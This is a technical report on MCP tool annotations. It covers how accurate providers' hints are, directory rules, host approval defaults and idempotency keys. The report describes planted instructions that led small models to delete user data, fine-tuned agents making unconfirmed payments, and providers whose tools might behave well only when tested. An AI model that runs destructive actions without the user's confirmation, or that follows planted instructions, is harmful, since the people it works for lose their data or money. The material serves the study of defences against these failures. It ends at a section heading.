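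Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted annotations on local servers, which run on the user's machine. He drew 400 at random from 7,258 registry entries for packages on npm, a public code library, and tried to start each one once, without repairs or login details. Only 195 started, and 194 of those offered tools. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no hints. Seventy-two servers annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. Afsar does not rule out partly annotated servers, because an earlier run found four.

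The share of tools without hints is 26.0% in the count of remote servers and 58.8% in Afsar's count. Pipeworx explains most of the difference, since the remote figure rises to 47.2% without it. The remaining gap could reflect a real difference between local and remote servers, but Afsar's sample is too small to settle this. Each server annotated all its tools or none, so his 2,766 tools amount to only 194 decisions. One server had 300 tools, so its choice alone moves the result by about 11 percentage points, nearly the whole remaining gap.

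The results also depend on which servers are surveyed. Afsar had run the same program on 24 reference and popular servers, and 41.5% of the tools on those that started lacked hints. A survey of well-known servers would therefore overstate how often tools have hints. Remote servers are becoming the more important group. By 22 August 2026 the registry listed 12,004 servers available only remotely and 10,530 only as local packages.

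### Whether the declarations are true

Neither count shows whether a hint is accurate. Trofimov and Novikov called no tools, and Afsar called none that had side effects. No published audit appears to compare the values of all four hints with what the tools do, though two studies of source code come close.

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the code of 19,200 tools, from 2,214 servers written in Python, with their plain-language descriptions. For each tool, a program collected the main function, the functions it calls up to three levels down, and sensitive operations such as web requests. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was then asked whether the description matched the code and, separately, whether it did not. If the two answers conflicted, the model weighed the reasoning behind both and gave a final verdict. Both questions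 were necessary because the model missed more than half of the real mismatches when asked only about a match, and reported too many false mismatches when asked only about a mismatch.

The model found a mismatch in 1,907 tools, which is 9.93% of the total, or 11.2% of the 17,030 tools that had a usable description. Such tools appeared on 35% of the servers. Most of the mismatched descriptions included something the code did not do or misstated the tool's function in some other way. Undeclared side effects were the main problem in 24.8% of the cases, or roughly 470 tools. For example, one tool's description mentioned only saving a file, but the code also changed the file's permissions. Another tool was described as converting PDFs locally but uploaded them to an outside service. A third was described as asking for the user's approval before submitting an order to a financial exchange, but it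 submitted the order without asking.

To measure the method's error rate, the researchers checked 200 flagged and 200 unflagged tools by hand. Eight of the flagged tools had no mismatch, and five of the unflagged tools had one. From this they calculate that the method finds 97% of mismatches, but that figure holds only for a sample split evenly between flagged and unflagged tools. If five in every 200 unflagged tools have a mismatch, the method missed about 380 among the roughly 15,100 it left unflagged. It would then find about 83% of mismatches, and the true share of tools with one would be about 13%. These estimates are rough because they rest on only five misses.

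*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had earlier examined misleading descriptions. Shi and colleagues report that it covered 10,240 servers. They rebuilt its method and found that it caught only 90 of the 197 mismatches in their hand-checked sample. The method targeted a narrower problem, behaviour that the description leaves out.

A description can be accurate while the hints next to it are wrong, so the mismatch rate is not an error rate for hints. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring how often hints are wrong in *When Neither Side Confirms*. They read the code of servers in 1,000 repositories from the registry, mainly to find out whether a person approves destructive calls. A program flagged tools as possibly destructive, and language models judged a sample of these and confirmed that 269 were. An estimated 5.4% of the destructive tools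 that the program could flag had a read-only or non-destructive label and no confirmation step of their own. Among all destructive tools, the share is at least 10.6%.

Some of these labels are not clearly wrong. Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, but the schema's wording makes it additive, so a provider could follow the schema and still be counted as mislabelling the tool. Two people who rechecked some of the models' judgments also found that a few reversible or harmless actions, such as renaming a project, had been classified as destructive. Yao and colleagues did not check `idempotentHint`, and nobody seems to have measured how often a tool with that label acts twice when a host repeats the call.

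### Why providers may label too mildly

Hosts give providers that want people to use their tools a reason to avoid the destructive label. In its review criteria for MCP servers, Anthropic explains that its Claude applications can run read-only tools without asking each time but always ask before running a destructive one. Each question interrupts the user and gives them a chance to refuse. If the label is wrong, the user bears most of the damage.

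Providers can also give tools mild labels unintentionally, by copying Quarkiverse's example or using a rule like StackOne's. Trofimov and Novikov do not infer intent from the values they measured. Intent does affect the remedy, because better examples and generators would help a careless provider, but only an outside check would stop one that benefits from the wrong label.

### What the directories require

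OpenAI and Anthropic run directories where users of ChatGPT and Claude can find servers, and both require hints for listing. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require explicit values for `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` on every tool. Providers no longer have to justify each value, but they can appeal if the automated review flags one.

OpenAI's definitions differ usefully from the schema's. A provider must set `destructiveHint` to true for irreversible messages and transactions as well as for deletions, and may not set it to false merely because an action can be undone. `email_invoice` therefore counts as destructive, which closes the gap left by the schema's wording. A tool that works only within a private account can count as closed-world even if another company hosts it, contrary to Outreach's practice.

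OpenAI's rules on read-only tools are stricter than HTTP's rules on read-only requests. Its *Remote MCP server review requirements* lists mismatched hints among the common reasons for rejection, and "write logs" among the actions that rule out a read-only label. OpenAI may mean only tools whose purpose is to write a log, but a provider that wants a listing can't count on HTTP's exception for logging.

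Anthropic requires each tool to have a title and either `readOnlyHint: true` or `destructiveHint: true`, whichever applies. It also applies the destructive label to tools that modify data. It rejects any tool that accepts both reading and writing methods, such as a general `api_request` tool, and tells the provider to split it. Anthropic says on a help page that missing annotations are the most common problem and cause 30% of rejections. Its directory policy also requires a tool's description to match precisely what the tool does.

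Both companies also restrict who can publish a server for someone else's service. OpenAI does not approve plugins that are mainly unofficial connectors, and Anthropic accepts only servers that use the provider's own interfaces or interfaces it legitimately passes on. The volunteer with the invoicing server would probably meet neither requirement. Whoever writes the hints in these directories is therefore more likely to know how the service behaves.

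An automated scan can check that the hints are present and do not obviously conflict with the tool's name or description. Anthropic scans every submission and lists it as "Community" by default. Its reviewers functionally test each tool only on servers that Anthropic selects for "Verified" status. Anthropic's *Connector verification* says that nobody at the company has reviewed Community connectors in depth, and Anthropic says elsewhere that even verification is not a security audit.

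Review catches some mistakes. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, Hyunje_kim reported being rejected for mismatched annotations without being told which tool was at fault. The developer suspected a tool that was marked as read-only but created a session on the company's servers. Someone who seemed to speak for the review team replied that setting `idempotentHint` was recommended but shouldn't be required. Anthropic's list of required hints also omits it. Both directories exclude tools that transfer money, so a wrong `idempotentHint` there is more likely to cause duplicate records or messages than duplicate payments.

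### Calling the tool and comparing states

A provider with a test account can check hints against behaviour. Let *s* be the state of the service before a call and *f*(*s*) its state after a call with certain arguments. The properties then become conditions that a test can check:

- Read-only: *f*(*s*) = *s*
- Purely additive: everything in *s* is still in *f*(*s*), unchanged
- Idempotent: *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*)
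- Reversible: there is a later operation *g* for which *g*(*f*(*s*)) = *s*

The tester records the state before the call, after it, and again after repeating it with the same arguments. For `create_invoice`, the records might show zero, one and two invoices, so the tool is not idempotent. For `delete_invoice`, they would show one, zero and zero, so that tool passes.

One failed test is enough to disprove a hint, but a pass covers only the arguments, starting state and timing that the tester tried. If the company ignores duplicate requests only within 24 hours of the first, the tool will pass when the call is repeated after one minute but may fail after two days. The tester can also miss effects outside the recorded state. Setting an invoice to "sent" twice leaves the same status in the database but sends the customer a second email, which someone will find only by checking the customer's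 inbox.

Outsiders find it harder to probe tools because they need an account and their calls have real effects. That may be why the large counts relied on definitions alone. The experiments in *ProbeID* (2026) used purpose-built pairs of tools with identical definitions but different behaviour, including one pair that stored data and another that required a login. Probing could distinguish the login pair because the genuine tool rejected an invalid login while the imitation accepted anything. However, probing would have missed an imitation that misbehaved only when it received an attacker's secret password. A dishonest provider could similarly make a tool behave well whenever it detected a test.

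Some tests check a tool's annotations without checking its behaviour. A test file reproduced on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, checks that a search tool for the file-sharing service Nextcloud has `openWorldHint` set to true, the value its developers chose. Such a test can catch accidental edits to the label, but it would still pass if the developers had chosen the wrong value.

### Reading the code

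Code analysis can find effects that tests did not trigger. If a tool marked read-only contains a command that deletes files, a reviewer has good reason to question the label. Shi and colleagues' method could be adapted for this by comparing the code with the hints instead of the tool's description.

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a program that combines code analysis with runs in an isolated environment to look for capabilities such as writing files, executing commands and using the network. In a trial on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the runs detected problems in all nine, regardless of programming language. This is weak evidence that the program would catch subtle mistakes in ordinary servers. Detecting a capability also doesn't show that the tool uses it, since a tool may be able to write files without doing so in normal use.

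Code analysis works best when the tool itself makes the change, as a local file server does. The volunteer's invoicing server only sends a request to the company, so its code doesn't show whether the company keeps deleted invoices for 30 days or erases them at once. That depends on the company's own code, which only the company can inspect.

### Watching for changes

A correct hint can become wrong later, or a provider can replace it after approval. OpenAI regularly fetches the tools of listed servers and compares their descriptions, inputs and annotations with the published versions. If something has changed, ChatGPT keeps using the old definition until the new one passes automated checks, so a provider can't change a tool's label from destructive to read-only without passing them.

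Such alerts need not be frequent. Afsar cites a study by Bharti that followed 19,099 registry servers for 89 days and found that only 8.6% rewrote their descriptions in that time. Those descriptions cover whole servers, however, and hints may change at a different rate. An unchanged label can also be inaccurate if the service behind it has changed.

OpenAI stores a tool's definition but no copy of the server's code, and a change to the code takes effect before any scan. If the invoicing company starts emailing customers whenever an invoice's status changes, `set_invoice_status` keeps its old hints and the change triggers no alert. The volunteer would find out only if the company told them or if they repeated the test and checked the inbox.

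## What host applications and models do with the declarations

A hint has no effect until a host or a model uses it. Suppose the model writes a call to `delete_invoice` on the volunteer's invoicing server. The host looks up the tool's annotations, applies its own rule to the hints and the user's settings, and then runs the call, blocks it, or shows the user a dialog with the tool's name and arguments. The host usually makes this decision in program code outside the model, so the decision doesn't depend on what the model has just read.

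The protocol lets each host decide how to act on a tool's hints. Its specification recommends that applications show confirmation prompts and always let a person deny a tool call, but nothing enforces either recommendation. Hungerford and colleagues noted on the Model Context Protocol blog that most hosts treat a server as trusted once it is installed. Those hosts therefore give hints from a stranger's server as much weight as hints from one that the user's employer runs.

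### Codex CLI and VS Code

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, uses three of the four hints. Yao and colleagues traced its default rule in the source code. Codex prompts unless the provider has marked a tool as read-only and not destructive, or as non-destructive and closed-world:

| `destructiveHint` | `readOnlyHint` | `openWorldHint` | What Codex CLI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | any value | any value | Prompts |
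| false or omitted | true | any value | Runs the call |
| false | false or omitted | false | Runs the call |
| false | false or omitted | true or omitted | Prompts |
| omitted | false or omitted | any value | Prompts |

The first row covers tools with contradictory labels. Under the schema, `destructiveHint` has no meaning on a read-only tool, but OpenAI states that an explicit destructive label always requires approval, even beside a read-only one. Codex skipped the prompt in that case until a code change titled *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls*. In that version, the function still did not require approval for a tool without hints, because it checked only whether each hint was explicitly true or false. The version that Yao and colleagues read applies the schema's cautious defaults to omitted hints.

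Visual Studio Code (VS Code) has a simpler rule. By default, it prompts before every MCP call unless the provider has marked the tool as read-only or the server runs in a sandbox. A destructive label makes no difference. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar option that Codex gained in July 2026. In this "writes" mode, Codex runs tools marked read-only without prompting and prompts before using any others. The user can't approve a tool for the rest of the session, so each change needs its own approval.

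With the annotations from the careful reading of the schema, the five invoicing tools would fare as follows:

| Tool | Codex CLI, default | Codex CLI, "writes" mode | VS Code, default | Host with no approval step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list_invoices` | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| `create_invoice` | Runs | Prompts | Prompts | Runs |
| `set_invoice_status` | Prompts | Prompts | Prompts | Runs |
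| `delete_invoice` | Prompts | Prompts | Prompts | Runs |
| `email_invoice` | Prompts | Prompts | Prompts | Runs |

Codex prompts for `email_invoice` because the tool is open-world, even though it is non-destructive by the schema's wording. The default rule therefore catches this irreversible action without a hint for irreversibility. But the result depends on how the provider interprets "open world". If the volunteer followed Outreach and marked every tool as open-world, Codex would also prompt for `create_invoice`, although the tool's behavior would not have changed.

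Users can override these rules. OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*, a page on Codex's settings, lists approval modes for a whole server and for individual tools. A tool's own setting takes precedence over its server's, according to *Configuration* (2026), a document in Codex's code repository. Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) explains that Codex can also block tools that their providers declare destructive or open-world. Blocking suits a user who never wants the agent to delete invoices and doesn't want to refuse each time.

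An approval prompt needs someone to answer it, but agents often run unattended. When Yao and colleagues ran Codex without an interactive user, it refused to delete a note because nobody could approve the call. Crush, another coding agent, approves calls automatically in such runs. Refusing a call can stop a task halfway and leave a partial state behind, but with automatic approval nobody checks the call before it runs.

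### What servers do before a destructive call

The server can also send the user a question through the host before it acts. This MCP feature, called elicitation, works only if the host supports it.

Yao and colleagues sorted destructive tools into five tiers by the strongest confirmation the server applies by default. They counted a tool as destructive if a call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

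| Tier | What the server does | Estimated share of destructive tools (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing, and the tool has no explicit destructive label | 70% (43–88%) |
| T1 | Sends a destructive label but never asks | 20% (6.1–44%) |
| T2 | Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself, such as `confirm=true` | 8.9% (4.4–16%) |
| T3 | Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise goes ahead | 0.2% |
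| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

The first two tiers make up an estimated 90% of destructive tools (confidence interval 82% to 95%), and the server has no confirmation step for them. T2 adds a confirmation step but doesn't require a person to complete it. In trial runs with a harmless deletion task, models filled in the confirmation flag themselves.

Few servers use elicitation. Of the 1,000 code repositories in the sample, 36 mention it, and 19 contain tools that by default request confirmation before a destructive action. These repositories contain 168 such tools. If the host cannot relay the request, 30 of the tools perform the action anyway, 100 accept confirmation from the model, and 38 do not perform it.

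Some developers don't have their server ask the user for confirmation because they expect the host to ask. A server for QGIS, a mapping program, leaves its own confirmation off by default for this reason, according to its documentation. A server for Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, has confirmation rules but goes ahead by default when the host can't relay the question to the user. Both defaults are reasonable if the host itself asks the user, but a server can't check whether it did.

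The 90% estimate is based on less data than the figure of 1,000 repositories implies, because the program that flagged possibly destructive tools missed most of them. To measure how many it missed, Yao and colleagues listed every tool in 40 of the repositories and found 319 destructive tools, of which the program had flagged only 54. Only those 40 repositories represent the missed 83% in the estimate. The total stays between 87% and 91% when any one of the 40 is left out, so the overall finding looks fairly robust. The split between T0 and T1 is much less certain, as the wide intervals show.

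The labels are also imperfect. Two language models agreed on whether a tool was destructive in 89% of cases, and a third model settled the rest. Two people rechecked 60 of the tools and chose the same tier as the models for 58. Of the 56 tools they felt sure about, five were harmless or reversible actions that the models had called destructive. Correcting for this would remove about 12% of the tools labelled destructive in the flagged sample. The sample also covers only public repositories in Python, TypeScript and JavaScript, so it leaves out companies that keep their server code private.

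### What hosts do by default

Yao and colleagues then examined 41 popular open-source hosts: 25 applications and 16 agent software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries developers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent traced how each host handles an ordinary MCP call in a fresh installation. A second agent from another company independently traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result each time.

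| Default for an ordinary MCP call | Hosts |
|---|---|
| Prompts, with a few exceptions | 7 |
| Decides from the annotations (Codex CLI) | 1 |
| Lets a language model judge the call (Qwen Code) | 1 |
| Has no approval step | 32 |

The 32 hosts without an approval step are all 16 SDKs and 16 of the 25 applications, including the coding agent Cline and the workflow tool n8n. Three of these applications have narrower checks that would miss an ordinary deletion. LobeHub, for instance, prompts only for blacklisted shell commands and paths to files that hold login credentials.

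A destructive label changed nothing on the 39 hosts other than Codex and Qwen Code. Some prompt the user with or without the label, and the rest ignore it. Setting `destructiveHint: true` on `delete_invoice` therefore adds no protection for users of these hosts. A read-only label has slightly more effect, since VS Code uses it to skip the prompt.

Counting the SDKs as hosts without approval is accurate but a little harsh, because developers build on them, and 12 of the 16 offer either an approval option or a way for developers to insert their own check before each call. The figure for applications better reflects what users encounter. If Qwen Code's automatic judge counts, 9 of the 25 applications (36%) have an approval step that blocks calls. This is close to the 37.2% that Majeed and colleagues found in a broader survey of MCP applications on GitHub, which Yao and colleagues cite.

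### What happens when tools and hosts meet

A person sees a destructive call before it runs if either the host or the server asks for approval. To estimate how often such calls would run without any enforced approval, Yao and colleagues paired each of their 269 destructive tools with each host and weighted the tools to reflect the wider registry. The share was 60.7% of pairs with the 25 applications and 74.9% of pairs across all 41 hosts.

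This result depends mostly on which hosts were studied. Sixteen of the 25 applications (64%) have no approval step, and servers rarely make up for it, so the share of unapproved pairs is 60.7%, just below 64%. Yao and colleagues then added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, which they assessed from documentation, and the share fell to 47.5%. That is almost exactly 25/32 of 60.7%, so the seven added hardly any unapproved pairs. Someone who uses only those products is much better protected by default than the 60.7% figure suggests.

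Planted instructions make the gap more serious. In tests by Yao and colleagues, such instructions led several low-cost models to delete data the user wanted to keep.

Yao and colleagues also calculated how the results for applications would change under three different defaults:

| Default | Destructive tool runs without approval | Server refuses a destructive call because it can't ask | User has to approve a harmless tool |
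|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the label is read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses if it can't ask | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

The first two percentage columns are shares of pairs with a destructive tool. The last column is a share of pairs whose tool the program had flagged as possibly destructive but the models classified as harmless.

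Universal host support for elicitation helps little because so few servers send questions for hosts to relay.

A host that prompts unless a label says otherwise is applying the schema's defaults. The only destructive calls it would still run without approval are those to the mildly labelled tools described earlier. The 5.4% is therefore the same figure as before, and it is again too low because the program missed many tools. A host could catch some of these destructive calls by following VS Code's rule, which skips the prompt only for read-only tools, but it would then also prompt for every harmless addition.

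If servers refused destructive calls whenever they couldn't ask the user for approval, no such call would run unapproved, but 71.0% of the pairs would end in a refusal because most hosts don't relay servers' questions. Across all 41 hosts, 14.4% of pairs would be refused needlessly, because the user has already agreed to the host's prompt but the server can't see that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest that the protocol should let a host declare that it obtains human approval. Servers could then refuse only when nobody had asked the user.

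All these figures weight each host equally, regardless of how many users it has, and they do not reflect how often people call a tool. They describe default settings, which users and companies can make stricter or looser. The share of real destructive calls that run without approval could therefore be well above or below 60.7%.

### Whether models act on what providers declare

Even on a host without an approval step, a model could in principle ask the user for approval itself. However, it can use only the hints it can see, and hosts often do not pass the annotations to the model.

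Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tested whether declarations help small models. They built EffectWorld, a simulated environment in which each tool has one of four effects, and each effect implies a rule for the model:

| Effect | Meaning | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result without using any stored data | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Skip the call if the answer is already known |
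| Read | Looks at data without changing it | Search for a product | Don't repeat the call unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Add an item to a cart | Read the current data first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Place an order | Propose the action and wait for the user to confirm |

Unlike in MCP, "destructive" here means irreversible, so it includes sending an email.

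Each tool also has an idempotence flag and a footprint, which lists the resources the tool reads and writes. For example, a tool that updates a calendar event reads and writes that one event, while a search reads all events. With these declarations, a program can replay an agent's calls and check, without a human or second model as judge, whether the agent asked before each destructive call, repeated a non-idempotent write, or changed something it had not read.

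Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on tasks with office tools such as a calendar and a mailbox. They then tested it on 547 online-shopping tasks with tools that were not in its training. The instructions in every version required the model to confirm irreversible actions, but only one version also stated each tool's effect in the tool's description.

| Version of the model | Tasks completed | Payments, cancellations and refunds without confirmation |
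|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 74.4% | 7 |
| Fine-tuned, effects hidden | 82.6% | 24 |
| Fine-tuned, effects shown | 83.9% | 19 |

Fine-tuning made the model better at the tasks but less careful with unfamiliar tools. Showing it the tools' effects reduced unconfirmed calls only from 24 to 19, which wasn't statistically significant. It did buy with confirmation more often, in 50% of purchase tasks instead of 32%. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the fine-tuned models had learned to ask for confirmation based on the names of the office tools. They had tried to prevent this by renaming the tools in a third of the office training examples for the version that saw effects, but that evidently wasn't enough. Because they changed the descriptions and names together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

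The untuned model made only 7 unconfirmed calls on the shopping tasks, but it was less reliable at other work. On 498 office tasks it made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls. It requested confirmation before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending a message. It seems to have tended to confirm before spending money, and training on other tools weakened that tendency. Unconfirmed calls on the shopping tasks also rose for three other small models, from one or two each before training to between 6 and 45 afterwards.

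The results don't show whether declarations help a model that hasn't been fine-tuned, because the comparison included no untuned version that saw the effects. The simulated user also approved every proposal it recognised, even one to act on the wrong item. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, so the findings may not apply to the far larger models behind commercial agents. More capable models can still make such mistakes. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a study by Jiapeng Li in which frontier agents often repeated a write whose outcome was uncertain. But that study concerned repeats, and a model might handle a clear label better than a missing answer.

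For now, a host following a rule acts on hints more dependably than a model using its judgement. The host applies the same rule to `delete_invoice` and to a tool the model has never encountered, and fine-tuning the model does not change the rule.

### Too many prompts or too few

The argument against prompting users about every call is that they stop reading the prompts. Let *q* be the probability that a call is harmful, *r* the probability that the user notices and refuses a harmful call, *L* the loss if a harmful call goes ahead, and *c* the loss from interrupting the user. A prompt is worthwhile if *q* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c*.

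Suppose one call in 1,000 would cause a loss of €200, and the user catches half of those when prompted. Each prompt then saves 10 cents on average. If it takes five seconds of someone's time at €36 an hour, it costs 5 cents and is worth showing. But if constant prompting has made the user click "allow" out of habit, and they catch only one harmful call in 20, the same prompt saves 1 cent and isn't worth showing. Prompts for harmless calls can therefore do harm beyond the time they take, by reducing *r* for harmful calls.

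Users have complained about the interruptions. In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported that ChatGPT asked for permission on every call to tools they had marked read-only, which one of them called "really tedious". In *Custom Internal App (MCP Server) Started Requesting Permission to Run All (read-only)*, a developer wrote that such prompts were too disruptive for colleagues to use ChatGPT effectively. Another user had solved a similar problem by also setting `destructiveHint` to false and re-adding the server. This is consistent with the host having applied the default of true to a read-only tool, though re-adding the server may have been enough by itself.

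These complaints show that users are irritated, but not how often they approve something harmful because they have stopped reading. Yao and colleagues counted whether a person had to decide, but did not study how carefully people decided. Their rise from 32.5% to 82.6% covers only harmless tools that looked destructive to a program, and it counts each tool once however often an agent calls it, so it doesn't mean that users would see two and a half times as many prompts.

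Hosts have tried several ways to reduce the number of approval prompts. GitHub's *Allowing tools* explains that its command-line agent, Copilot CLI, runs read-only operations automatically and asks before making changes. VS Code lets users approve a particular command, website or folder for one session or permanently. Narrower approvals allow fewer unintended actions. Approving `set_invoice_status` for a session covers every invoice and status, while approving `run_query` covers any command the database accepts.

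A second language model can also make some of the approval decisions. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes an optional level at which a model judges each call and the user sees only those it doesn't approve. It includes a warning that the model can make mistakes. Codex has a similar automatic reviewer. According to Vaughan, calls to tools labeled read-only skip that reviewer in "writes" mode, so it has fewer calls to review but can't catch a tool that is falsely labeled.

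On the available evidence, prompting the user by default for unlabelled tools seems the better choice where calls can delete data, contact people or spend money. An extra click is a small, visible inconvenience, while a single wrong deletion can cause large and permanent losses. Providers can then remove most unnecessary prompts by labelling their harmless tools. However, this also gives them a stronger incentive to understate their tools' side effects. Even an honest provider whose server already asks the user for confirmation has a reason to mislabel a tool as read-only, since the host would otherwise ask the same question again.

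### Read-only modes, policies and parallel calls

A host can also use hints to decide which tools the model sees. If it hides every tool that isn't marked read-only, a user can let an agent answer questions about invoices without having to judge any approval prompts. In March 2026, Hungerford and colleagues wrote on the Model Context Protocol blog that they knew of no host that let users filter tools by their annotations or showed the annotations in its approval dialogs. The closest equivalent they named was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had turned on.

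Companies can feed hints into a policy engine, a program that applies an organisation's rules to every call. A rule might require approval for destructive tools, or block open-world tools once an agent has read private data. The second rule guards against dangerous combinations of tools, which no single tool's label reveals. In *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems*, the company Stacklok describes a gateway that can automatically approve read-only tools from its own registry and require a person's approval for destructive or open-world ones. Stacklok says it has checked those annotations against the servers' source code. If the checks are thorough, they are a better reason to trust a hint than the fact that someone installed the server, though they can't reveal what a remote service does with the request.

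Read-only labels can also make agents faster. Since a release on 26 May 2026, Codex has run tools marked read-only in parallel, according to MintMCP's *MCP fixes and known issues in Codex*. Vaughan (2026), in *MCP readOnlyHint in Codex CLI*, explains that the label affects only scheduling in this case and that tools without annotations don't gain this concurrency. Running reads in parallel is safe because their order doesn't matter. For example, looking up two invoices gives the same results whichever comes first. But if a tool marked read-only actually writes data, the calls can interfere and cause an intermittent error.

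EffectWorld's footprints allow more than this. If `set_invoice_status` declared that it reads and writes only the invoice named in the call, a host could safely change two different invoices at once and make two changes to the same invoice one after the other. Commutativity is a property of pairs of operations, but the provider can still describe each tool separately, because the host compares the footprints once it knows the arguments. This works only if the footprints are complete. If every status change also updates a shared total that the volunteer doesn't know about, the footprints won't show the conflict.

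## Idempotency keys and safe retries

An idempotency key lets the caller safely repeat a request after a timeout, such as the one in the payment example. The caller creates a new key for each action and sends that key with every attempt. The service acts on the first request with the key and responds to later ones without repeating the action.

A request to charge €50 might look like this:

```http
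POST /charges HTTP/1.1
Idempotency-Key: "5f0c7a52-6f0e-4b7e-9a43-0d8e2b1c9f16"
Content-Type: application/json

{"customer": "c_17", "amount_cents": 5000, "currency": "EUR"}
```

The draft internet standard by Jena and colleagues specifies the `Idempotency-Key` header. Version 08, dated 22 October 2026, may still change or be replaced at any time. The practice is older than the draft, which lists Stripe, Adyen and Worldpay among the payment companies that already use a header of this name. PayPal calls its header `PayPal-Request-Id`, and Square puts the key in the body of the request. A provider that wraps several of these services therefore has to send the key in the form each one uses.

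### How a service recognises a repeat

The draft defines the service's answers but leaves the storage to the service owner. A typical implementation works like this:

1. The service reads the key and the payload, which is the content of the request. If the operation requires a key and there is none, the service answers with status 400 and a link to its documentation.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the payload, for example a checksum of the customer, amount and currency.
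3. It tries to insert a record containing the customer's account, the key, the fingerprint and the status "in progress". The table accepts only one record for each combination of account and key.
4. If the insertion succeeds, the request is new and the service charges the card.
5. It saves the result in the record, changes the status to "finished" and sends the result to the caller.
6. If the insertion fails, the service has seen the key before and chooses its answer from the existing record.

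| What the existing record shows | Answer | What the caller should do |
|---|---|---|
| Same fingerprint, finished | The saved result | Continue with the task |
| Same fingerprint, in progress | Status 409 | Wait, then send the same request again |
| Different fingerprint | Status 422 | Correct the request, or use a new key for a new action |

The third step has to be atomic, meaning that the service checks for a record and creates one in a single operation. If it did these separately, two copies of a request that arrived together could both pass the check, and the service would charge the card twice.

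The draft makes the fingerprint optional, but leaving it out is risky. Suppose an agent charges €50 and then mistakenly reuses the key for a charge of €70. Without a fingerprint, the service would return the saved result of the first charge, and the agent might conclude that the customer had paid €70. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) reports that Stripe guards against this by returning the original charge if a key is reused with the same parameters and rejecting the key if they differ.

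The service owner also has to decide which failures to save. If the service saves a declined payment, a repeat with the same key returns the same refusal even after the customer has added money to the account, so the agent needs a new key to try again. If the service was too busy to start the request, it can delete the record and accept the same key later. For errors other than the three above, Jena and colleagues refer callers to the service's documentation.

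### Scope and expiry

Two customers may choose the same key, especially a short one like "invoice-1". A service that looked up results by key alone would then give the second customer the first customer's result, and an attacker could read other people's results by guessing keys. Jena and colleagues therefore recommend using random keys and looking up each key together with customer details that only the service knows.

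Services can delete old keys, but the draft requires them to publish their expiry policy. If a service deletes keys after 24 hours, it will treat a repeat after 25 hours as a new request and charge the card again. This matters for agents because a run may pause overnight until someone approves the next step. An MCP tool definition has no field for the expiry period, so the provider has to put it in the description.

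### A crash between acting and recording

The service can crash after charging the card but before saving the result. If the action only changes data in the database that holds the key's record, the service owner can prevent this by writing the change and the record in one transaction, which saves both or neither. An invoicing company can do this when `create_invoice` only adds a row to its own database.

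A card charge happens at another company, so no single transaction covers both the charge and the service's record of it. After the crash, the record is still marked "in progress", and the service doesn't know whether the charge went through. If it deletes the record, the next repeat may charge the card again, but if it keeps the record and does nothing else, every repeat gets a 409 and the agent never learns the result. The service therefore needs a recovery program that finds old unfinished records and checks with the card processor what happened to each charge.

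Recording the key before acting is still better. If the service acted first and recorded the key afterwards, a crash between the two steps would leave it with no record of the charge, and the next retry would charge again.

### Passing the key on

An idempotency key prevents duplicate actions only as far as each program passes it on to the next. Suppose the host sends a key to the volunteer's invoicing server, but that server creates a new key each time it calls the company's API. The company will then treat two attempts by the host as separate requests and create two invoices.

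The server should instead forward the host's key or derive a new one from it by a fixed rule. A tool that creates an invoice and then emails it could add "create" to the key for the first request and "email" for the second. If the server restarts halfway, it derives the same two keys again. A server can also keep a table that links the caller's identifier to the one the underlying system uses. *Tasks* (Bansal and Chang, 2025), an early proposal for long-running calls in MCP, describes such a table and treats it as a minor burden, though the table has to survive a restart.

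If the invoicing company doesn't accept idempotency keys, the volunteer can still recognise repeated requests from the host. But if the server's own request to the company times out, the volunteer can't safely retry it.

### Why `idempotentHint` cannot replace a key

`idempotentHint` describes a tool, while an idempotency key identifies one intended action. If a user wants two identical invoices for the same customer, the agent is right to call `create_invoice` twice with the same arguments. The service can't tell from the hint whether the second call is a retry or a request for a second invoice. If the provider made the tool idempotent by ignoring identical calls, the user could never get the second invoice.

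If a tool requires an idempotency key, it can treat calls with the same key as attempts to create one invoice and calls with different keys as requests for separate invoices. The provider can then truthfully set `idempotentHint` to true, because "the same arguments" now includes the key. The guarantee lasts only until the key expires. If the key is optional, the hint should stay false, since a call without a key can still create a duplicate.

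An MCP tool can hint that it is idempotent, but MCP has no standard field for the host to give it a key. In March 2026 a developer, MarlzRana (2026), pointed out this gap in *wip* and proposed an `idempotencyKey` parameter for tool calls so that hosts could retry after a timeout. The proposal is now closed. Providers can add their own input for the key, usually for the model to fill in, but a host can't rely on it having the same name in every tool.

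### How MCP handles a lost response

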